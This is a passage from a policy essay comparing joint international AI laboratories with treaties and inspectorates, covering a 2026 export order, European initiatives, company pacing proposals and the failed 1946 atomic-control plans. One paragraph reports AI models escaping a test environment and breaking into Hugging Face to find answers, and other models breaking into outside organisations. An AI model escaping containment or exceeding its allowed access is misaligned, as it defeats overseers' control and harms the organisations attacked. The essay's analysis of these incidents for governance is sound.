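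Abecassis and colleagues reply that success doesn't depend only on money. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less, and the partnership could bet on new methods rather than scale. They also see an unmet demand for reliable AI in industries that won't use systems they can't trust. Both strategies are sensible for a competitor with less money, but richer competitors can pursue them too.

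### The export order of June 2026

Seven months after the Blueprint came out, the US government provided an example of what the Blueprint had warned about. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, and had given it only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. On 2 June 2026 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access.

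On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Fable is a more restricted version of Mythos for the general public. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was legally novel because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

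ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was able to start testing Mythos 5 only about three months after Anthropic offered it access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The access was for defensive purposes and did not include the newer version 5.1. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides were still negotiating the terms of the offer. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The common account that Europe received Mythos and lost it ten days later is therefore wrong for ENISA, at least. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, gives this account and adds that Europe regained access on 1 July. It is less clear whether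 NATO had access and lost it. The Next Web lists NATO among the bodies that did, but the same article wrongly lists ENISA too.

ENISA never had the access it supposedly lost, and some of the delay had nothing to do with Washington, since Anthropic and the EU took months to agree on the nature and scope of that access. The order was not aimed at Europe either, because Americans also lost the models, but Americans got them back first. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). When the remaining restrictions ended a few days later, Fable returned to the public, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. ENISA, an allied agency with a standing invitation, had to wait until September, which is good evidence for dependency.

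Hatz, who co-wrote the Blueprint, and Andersson Lipcsey make a second argument from the events of that summer. In July, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to such models does nothing to make them safe, because safety depends on decisions during training and testing, such as whether to reward honesty. A country that only buys AI has no part in those decisions. They want Sweden to join a partnership that starts with a few countries and expands later, and suggest that Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and finance.

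A partnership would give Sweden a say in how the partnership trains its own models, but not in how OpenAI or Anthropic train theirs. The models that broke into other people's systems came from those two companies, so Swedish hospitals and banks would remain exposed to the same accidents. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey attribute the July incidents partly to lowered safeguards and badly configured test environments. A new laboratory with less experience could easily make the same mistakes.

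### What Europe is building

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki summarise the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 plan for an EU institute that would compete with the leading companies by 2026. They estimated that it would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on no more than five campuses with fast connections between them. They wanted the Commission to hire people from industry who had built such clusters, and famous researchers who would attract others. Sensitive work would have tight security, while other research would stay open. Member countries and companies would hold shares and receive dividends from the models the institute sold.

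The nearest thing to this institute is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion. That apparently includes €800 million over five years from private partners such as Schwarz Digits, a German technology company, and the American chip maker AMD. The countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. The legal body that will run the laboratory still needs formal approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up. Work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

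A hundred million GPU-hours a year equals about 11,400 GPUs running nonstop. The Centre for Future Generations' plan called for superchips with two GPUs each, about 400,000 GPUs in all, so EFAI will have roughly 3% as many. If its chips perform like Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their top speed, a training run using a full year's allowance would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a seventh of the limit above which MacAskill would require developers to ask permission. Newer chips might double or triple the figure, but it would still be under the limit. The allowance is also fixed for five years, while the leaders' spending keeps multiplying.

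EFAI's founders describe research "beyond large language models" that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing for a university, so they do not seem to be planning to compete directly with the richer American and Chinese laboratories. They are betting that the next breakthrough will come from a different method, which an open laboratory with good people might find. But they also want to publish openly, so the American and Chinese laboratories could learn of a breakthrough as soon as the paper came out. All seven founding countries are in the EU, which leaves out Canada, Britain and South Korea, where several of the Blueprint's authors work.

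The EU's other schemes have more money or more members, but none is a joint frontier laboratory. In July 2026 the EU opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories with a planned €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The Blueprint had forecast that five of them would be delivering chips by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. Nineteen EU countries are backing an industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). RAISE, the initiative that the Centre for Future Generations feared would lack focus, now includes a scheme in which companies and foundations pledge models, computing and data to scientists. Nvidia and Google DeepMind are among the first contributors (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical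 research*), so the scheme is useful to scientists but does little to make Europe independent of American suppliers.

Supporters keep warning that time is short. Reddel and Pataki thought in 2024 that the EU might be facing its last chance to catch up. In September 2026, a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager gave Europe one year to act and set a target of 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). In November, an EU envoy put the remaining time at 12 to 18 months (Euronews, 2026, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*). The deadline has shifted, but the gap is real, and funding has so far fallen short of what the warnings call for.

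### Whether a lagging laboratory is worth having

If the partnership stays well behind the frontier, it probably does little to speed up the race, but it also leaves its members dependent. Abecassis and colleagues accept this, and write that only "frontier-competitive capabilities" would reduce the risks of dependency and weakness. But if the partnership catches up, it becomes one more developer trying to defend a lead or overtake a rival, which is what advocates of a single project want to avoid.

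Supporters of a partnership hope that it would compete differently, because it would have no shareholders demanding quick profits and its government customers would care about trustworthiness. Abecassis and colleagues expect a "race-to-the-top", in which other laboratories become more responsible in order to keep their researchers. That may happen, but researchers who worry about a company's conduct can still work there. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that none of this makes a partnership "safety-leaning by default". Governments have their own reasons to hurry, and the Blueprint gives them several. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that in December she joined the Paris conference at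 which Emmanuel Macron said that Europe could win the race.

Even a successful partnership would run on American chips, as the Blueprint acknowledges in its notes. A government that can require a licence for access to a model can also require one for hardware. But depending on foreign chips is not as bad as depending on foreign models. A foreign company can cut off access to a model on its servers the same day, whereas chips already installed in Finland keep working, which gives their owners a few years to find other suppliers. The partnership would therefore gain time, which has some value, but less than the sovereignty its supporters promise.

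Abecassis and colleagues answer that the investment would have benefits even if the laboratory never reached the frontier. The laboratory would still bring researchers home, produce good datasets and teach governments how to use AI. If progress stalled, the data centres would serve other national purposes. They also expect a second-rank model to give the partner countries bargaining power, though this benefit is much harder to predict.

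Expertise is the most convincing benefit, particularly for anyone who wants international oversight later. An inspectorate will need people who have trained large models and know where to look for problems, and most of them now work for the companies it would inspect. But governments can acquire much of that expertise without building a competitor. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models for hacking ability itself rather than rely on developers' reports. The Commission is already preparing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

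Britain has tried something close to this. Its AI Security Institute tests models that others build, and was one of the first bodies outside the United States to examine Mythos. Britain still did not get an exemption in June, and Techzine reports that the institute, like ENISA, did not receive version 5.1. Testing skills can get a country early access while Washington allows it. To be safe from a refusal, a country needs a good enough model of its own, and EFAI's budget is much too small to build one.

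## The case for standards and verification first

A country that cannot afford to build a competitive model can still help write the rules for the companies that have one. Supporters of the oversight-first view want governments to start with these rules and leave any joint project until later, but they disagree about the first step. Some would begin with a treaty, others with national laws or with evaluators inside the companies. A few would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

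### Red lines, then an agency

The most direct version of the argument is that a joint project is a distraction and could be put off, possibly forever. Governments would first sign a treaty forbidding a short list of AI capabilities and uses, then create an agency like the IAEA to verify compliance.

Supporters of red lines believe that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research. A large new laboratory might learn how to make AI safe, but that would not solve the problem if AI is dangerous mainly because nobody can make developers stop. Supporters also think a catastrophe could come within months or years, about as long as a new laboratory would need to hire staff and build data centres.

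They also argue that most kinds of "CERN for AI" would change little. A new public laboratory would probably trail the leaders by two or three generations, and a safety research centre would publish results that companies could ignore. The exception is a pause combined with a merger of the leading developers, which most supporters of red lines would welcome but don't expect. The heads of these companies are rivals who would not readily work for one another, and even Mistral, which is well behind, would probably resist being absorbed. Setting up a new agency looks much easier than merging companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

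This exception narrows the dispute. MAGIC, the consortium with an exclusive mandate, is more or less a pause plus a pooled laboratory, so advocates of red lines argue that it won't happen, not that it would be bad. They argue that a laboratory without an exclusive mandate, such as the one the bridge powers might build, would do little for safety even if it succeeded.

Red lines also already have some support from companies and governments. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. The American executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to define a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. And the idea is easy to explain. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, considered asking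 for an inspectorate too but left it out, mainly because it sounded too technical to attract wide support.

But a threshold does little if the developer decides whether to check it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking ability, the highest risk rating in its safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for those ratings, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026). This is good evidence that enforcement is scarce, because OpenAI had set its own limit and kept the power to decide who, if anyone, would monitor it.

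Evidence also suggests that research is scarce. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Supporters of red lines can answer that this is a reason to forbid the next step until someone has that proof. That seems right for the first few years. But eventually somebody has to decide whether a forbidden system has become safe enough to allow, and inspectors cannot determine that by enforcing the ban.

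The proposed order, with the agreement first and the institution second, has some precedent. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added controls on particular chemicals later. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act before technical bodies had settled all its thresholds. In the nuclear case, which supporters also cite, the institution came first. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much of its inspection work, according to a note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. AI has no such agency yet, so the treaty would have to create one.

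### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants both an inspectorate and a joint project. The Future of Life Institute took its pairing of the two from a proposal he wrote with the support of a $15,000 grant from the institute. His longer September 2024 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how each institution might grow.

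National regulation comes first. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and later have to assess its risks or get approval. They would then improve their security and report how their data centres were being used. Finally, they would need a regulator's permission to release the riskiest models. An International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of government safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. The agency would certify national regulatory regimes, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. The fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would carry out frontier training runs.

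Belfield calls these four "scenarios" and does not make any of them wait for the one before. The partnership has its own sequence, from a pilot project to larger investments, then to absorbing the remaining developers, and finally to "agreements with adversaries". The pilot could start before the agency exists. Belfield therefore puts oversight first in deciding who may buy chips, but is fairly flexible about timing. Under his sequence, China would be negotiating with a project that had already absorbed its allied competitors, whereas supporters of red lines want China's signature at the start.

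Belfield thinks inspection is more feasible for AI than for nuclear technology. The sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Only five to ten companies could afford frontier training, so regulators would have few developers to watch. Afina and Lewis (2023) disagree, arguing in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two technologies are too different for the analogy to help. Belfield's case depends on compute remaining the main driver of progress. He admits that his plans would be much less attractive if developers made their algorithms much more efficient or could spread training across many small sites.

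Belfield also expected regulation to grow steadily because each institution would create pressure to strengthen it and close loopholes. That has not happened in the United States. One of his starting points was the 2023 executive order that made developers report large training runs, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The chip export controls he wanted to build on have lasted better, perhaps because they restrict other countries more than American companies.

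### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes the annotated draft treaty mentioned above. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published its own draft agreement to halt development through a coalition led by the United States and China.

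The book's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency and gives it three levels of control over training:

| Compute used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, and the agency can monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless the agency's council grants an exception |

Further training of an existing model would have a limit of 10²³ FLOP, lower than the limit for a new model. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit for a new model. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with as much compute as GPT-4.

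Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into facilities that the agency could inspect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size would take about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold, about six months to reach the ceiling for further training of an existing model, and five years to reach the level at which new models are banned. A cheat with one small undeclared cluster would therefore do better to improve an existing model, and anyone can download the weights of quite capable ones. This may be why the draft also restricts some AI research, though research is harder to inspect than a data centre and restricting it is much more controversial.

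The agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto. A simple majority could order a surprise inspection, while an exception to the training ban would need two thirds. In an emergency, the director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. An inspectorate that must act quickly needs rules like these, but accepting them would be a large concession for Washington, which could block any decision under MacAskill's plan for a joint project.

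Countries that refused to join would get no advanced AI chips. The drafters want members to treat a single non-member building superintelligence as a danger comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. So the treaty relies much more on threats than on rewards. Its regular budget pays for the agency, while extra money for safety research and beneficial uses of AI depends on voluntary contributions.

The drafters say they are not policymakers and their numbers are guesses, but they are more confident about the order of steps. They advise against smaller first steps that would only preserve the option of a halt, because they doubt the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

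### Miotti's change of emphasis

Andrea Miotti has worked on both sides of the dispute over order. In 2023 he was one of the main advocates of MAGIC, a proposed joint AI laboratory. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with Tolga Bilge and others, puts the laboratory later in the sequence. In its first phase, governments prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and regulate the kinds of AI that might lead to it. In the second, they build international institutions to make the prohibition last, including a pooled laboratory called GUARD. People develop much more powerful AI, under human control, only in the third phase.

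By 2026 the prohibition had become the most prominent demand of ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, asks visitors to help prohibit the development of superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act without waiting for another "warning shot".

This is a change of emphasis, since Miotti's 2023 timetable already put a cap on compute and a treaty before MAGIC. The public now hears about the prohibition rather than the multinational laboratory. A prohibition is easier to propose to a member of parliament, and campaigners can ask for it without first settling who would run the laboratory or where it would be. But the laboratory was also what MAGIC offered in exchange for giving up frontier AI, and what would eventually make more powerful systems possible. A campaign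 for prohibition alone leaves others to supply that incentive and a route to those systems.

### What the companies ask for

The leading companies have also begun asking for international oversight, though none is asking for a merger. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both called for something like an IAEA for AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement. Hassabis has also supported a CERN for AI, as Akash Wasil noted in a 2024 article for Lawfare, so he doesn't necessarily see the two ideas as competing.

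In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each frontier company first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Last, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. He adds that the steps may overlap.

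This nearly reverses the red-lines order, because the people who check compliance arrive before there is an international agreement to comply with. The advantage is speed. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that evaluators have begun work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists some of what they would monitor, including how much AI research AI itself performs and how the company divides its compute. The drawback is that a company can dismiss evaluators it has invited. Amodei wants legislation to require evaluators.

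In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed common limits on AI capability. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved. Each company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

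Any limit needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (a lower score is better). Perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in MAGIC, Belfield's paper and the MIRI draft because it reflects gains from better algorithms. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

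Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to using perplexity alone as a limit. Pachocki's measure describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through more reinforcement learning.

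This is a fairly technical disagreement between two companies that now both want to slow down, but an inspectorate would face the same problem. Measuring compute could miss better algorithms, and measuring perplexity could miss gains from reinforcement learning. Testing finished models could show what they can do, but only after they had been built. A treaty would probably need several measures and a quick way to revise them.

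The companies' proposals also serve their own interests. A shared limit on the frontier would let today's leaders keep their position, models, chips and customers, whereas a merger would take away at least some of these. That does not make the proposals insincere. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its security, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The gap between the voluntary wait and the proposed legal one gives some idea of how much caution a company will accept while its competitors are free to do less.

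Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that Amodei's plan leaves international agreement until too late. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot slow down for long enough alone. Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He expects even an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

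The disagreement is less about institutions than about how hard the technical problem is. If it can be solved in a year or two, American legislation and evaluators inside American companies might provide most of the oversight needed, and a treaty could follow, but if it takes ten years, the treaty matters most.

### Who would join

Countries need a reason to accept rules that restrict them. The IAEA inspects its members but also helps them use nuclear technology for medicine and power. An agency that only inspected data centres would have less to offer, and the countries most worth inspecting could most easily refuse.

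Belfield answers that his agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, and that membership would bring access to advanced chips. This is probably the best reply available. Brazil or Nigeria might accept inspections to get chips they could not otherwise buy, but the offer is weaker for the United States, which already has most of the chips, and for China, which makes some of its own. The plan also relies on part of the project-first case, since someone has to develop the AI whose benefits members would share.

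Membership does not guarantee compliance either. Wasil examines how the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that an AI equivalent must allow for the difficulties they met. Syria, for example, joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013, but inspectors later found that the Syrian air force had kept using them. Brundage similarly argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that inspectors could find the largest data centres and check what happens to the chips in them, but that this would not be enough to prevent a crisis.

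These cases count against relying on inspectors alone, but they hardly support a joint project without them. Inspectors warn other governments, which still have to decide how to respond. Without inspectors, partners in a joint project might learn about a member's secret programme only when it succeeded.

### How strong the standards would be

Governments can agree on standards quickly if they require very little. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that its terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, and are all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive because the accord encourages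 other companies to adopt steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Britain wants a stronger agreement, the Manchester Compact, from its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The proposed compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for incident reports and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Its central principle, in the words of the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. OpenAI published nearly the same sentence on the same day. Negotiators still have most of the work to do if a government and a company it hopes to restrain can both endorse the principle so easily. Inspectors could not check whether humanity was in control in the way they could check whether a company had reported an incident.

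Britain has also reversed Belfield's order. It will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). British legislation therefore depends on other governments, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both the United States and China. Belfield's order takes longer to produce a summit declaration, but each country would have working rules in the meantime.

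Supporters of red lines accept that the first treaty may be weak and expect governments to tighten it, as they did with the rules on the ozone layer. Tightening it requires somebody to measure what is going wrong and propose stricter limits. If the agency is created years after the treaty, nobody has that job until then. This is a good reason to create at least a small technical staff at the same time as the treaty, as the MIRI draft does.

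### Whether there is time

Negotiation might take too long. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals followed nine years of intermittent talks. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Even if Britain gets its G20 agreement in 2027, such a swarm may already be possible by then, and inspectors would come later still.

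Joint projects are slow too, so the objection about speed favours them less than it seems to. Even EFAI, the new European laboratory, won't begin work until the second quarter of 2027, although its founders already share a legal system and don't have to agree on inspectors. A merger of the American and Chinese leaders would take far longer to negotiate. The faster alternatives are measures that need no treaty, such as evaluators inside companies or a national limit on training.

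Oversight-first plans can start with those measures, and some small agreements with China may also come quickly. Amodei mentions a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House arranged during a Chinese state visit in September. World leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this call for the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

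Reaching an agreement that binds both the United States and China is the slow part. A pause would allow time to negotiate one, but a country that pauses alone uses up its lead during the talks. Lifland accepts that loss and would resume development if the talks failed. Treaty supporters who reject a unilateral pause have to hope that a few months' delay by companies and some national laws will be enough for the years that diplomacy takes.

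## What earlier international projects show about the order

Governments have argued about this order before, over atomic energy. In January 1946, five months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the new technology. Only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was secretly trying to build one. By the end of June the two governments had proposed taking steps in nearly opposite orders, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

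### Why American planners gave up on inspection alone

In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, proposed the first detailed American plan for controlling atomic weapons. Countries would start by sharing basic science, then accept a UN inspection system, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A month later the State Department loosened the sequence so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left key passages about the stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, and had to put them back after President Truman objected. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count this among the diplomats' missteps. The episode also suggests how much the order mattered in Washington before the UN talks had begun.

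In March 1946 five consultants to the State Department proposed a much more radical plan. They were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, and three company executives. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is usually named after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it. The five worked on it almost full time for more than seven weeks. Their views differed widely at first and they expected only to list some options, but they ended up agreeing on the essentials of a plan.

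*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considers it unrealistic to rely on a treaty outlawing atomic weapons, even one backed by inspectors. As long as countries ran their own uranium plants, each would worry that another was getting ahead, and inspectors alone could not police that rivalry. The report therefore proposes that an international organisation take over the dangerous work, which it presents as the way to make the problem "both hopeful and manageable". This would also make inspection easier. If one organisation owned every legal uranium mine, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what its owner planned to do with the ore.

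The new organisation, an Atomic Development Authority, would mine and refine all the raw material for bombs and reactors. It would run its own reactors and do research, including on explosives. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, which the authority would license, inspect and supply with "denatured" fuel that supposedly nobody could use in a weapon. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

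This is arguably the best argument for putting the project first, but it applies only to a project with an exclusive mandate, such as MAGIC. If the authority had run some reactors while countries kept running their own, the rivalry would have continued, so the argument gives little support to a partnership of bridge powers.

The plan also needed a reliable line between safe and dangerous work, and the consultants drew theirs in the wrong place. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing doesn't work, although experts believed at the time that it did. The power stations that the plan left under national control would therefore have needed much closer inspection, which the consultants were trying to avoid. As algorithms improve, a compute threshold could similarly end up in the wrong place.

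Although the consultants put the project first, they did not ask the United States to disarm first. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee described four stages at which the country might disclose what it knew:

1. During the negotiations, other governments would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work. The committee thought this might shorten a capable country's five-year weapons programme by as much as a year.
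2. When the authority opened, it would receive most of the remaining science.
3. When it was ready to run industrial plants, it would receive the technical know-how.
4. It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end, when it took over research on explosives.

The United States could keep making bombs after the authority opened, and its own government would decide when to stop. The consultants admitted that their plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly. They accepted this because, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

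### Baruch, Gromyko and the fear of going first

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to represent the United States on the UN commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan considerably. Under his version, private companies would do most of the mining and refining, under licence or inspection. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including an atomic attack. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

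Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and check that countries complied, but the Soviet Union would have a veto over both. Each country would punish its own violators.

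Each side preferred the order that would leave it better off if the agreement collapsed after the first step. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs and gained information about Soviet uranium. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs, though not the knowledge of how to make more, and the Soviet Union would have had a weapons programme that nobody had inspected. Zaidi and Dafoe call the first arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have walked away early and lost little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. Baruch, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

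Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that smaller steps, with a few bombs given up for each batch of information, would have been enough. The two sides disagreed about their relative strength and about what each concession was worth. Openness also conflicted with security, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed a great deal about Soviet defences. Soviet leaders thought that giving foreigners such wide access was itself a threat.

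Neither government tried very hard to overcome these problems. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme. Baruch spent much of his effort opposing the Security Council veto, which critics correctly called irrelevant because countries could go to war against a violator whatever the Council decided. In December ten members of the commission voted for his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which defeated it.

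Many American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the wartime bomb project and had signed the covering letter to the consultants' report, considered Soviet industry hopelessly backward. In 1948 he compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

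Advocates of AI agreements draw several lessons from this failure. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly, and mentions the weaker IAEA that followed in 1957. That comparison is a little unfair to the 1946 plans, because the IAEA had an easier task. By 1957 both superpowers had large arsenals and nobody was asking them to disarm. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* emphasises governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, which certainly contributed to the failure. But Soviet leaders objected to intrusive inspection as well as to international ownership, so the episode doesn't favour an inspectorate over a joint project.

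Like the red-lines plan for AI, Gromyko's proposal put the ban first and the means of checking it later. But Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy weapons it already had, while a red line against something nobody has built doesn't require anyone to disarm. A country that accepts one gives up only what it might have gained by crossing it. This advantage shrinks as the limit gets stricter. A cap as low as MAGIC's would halt existing work, and the United States would probably ask for proof that China had stopped too before agreeing to it.

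### Intelsat's unequal start

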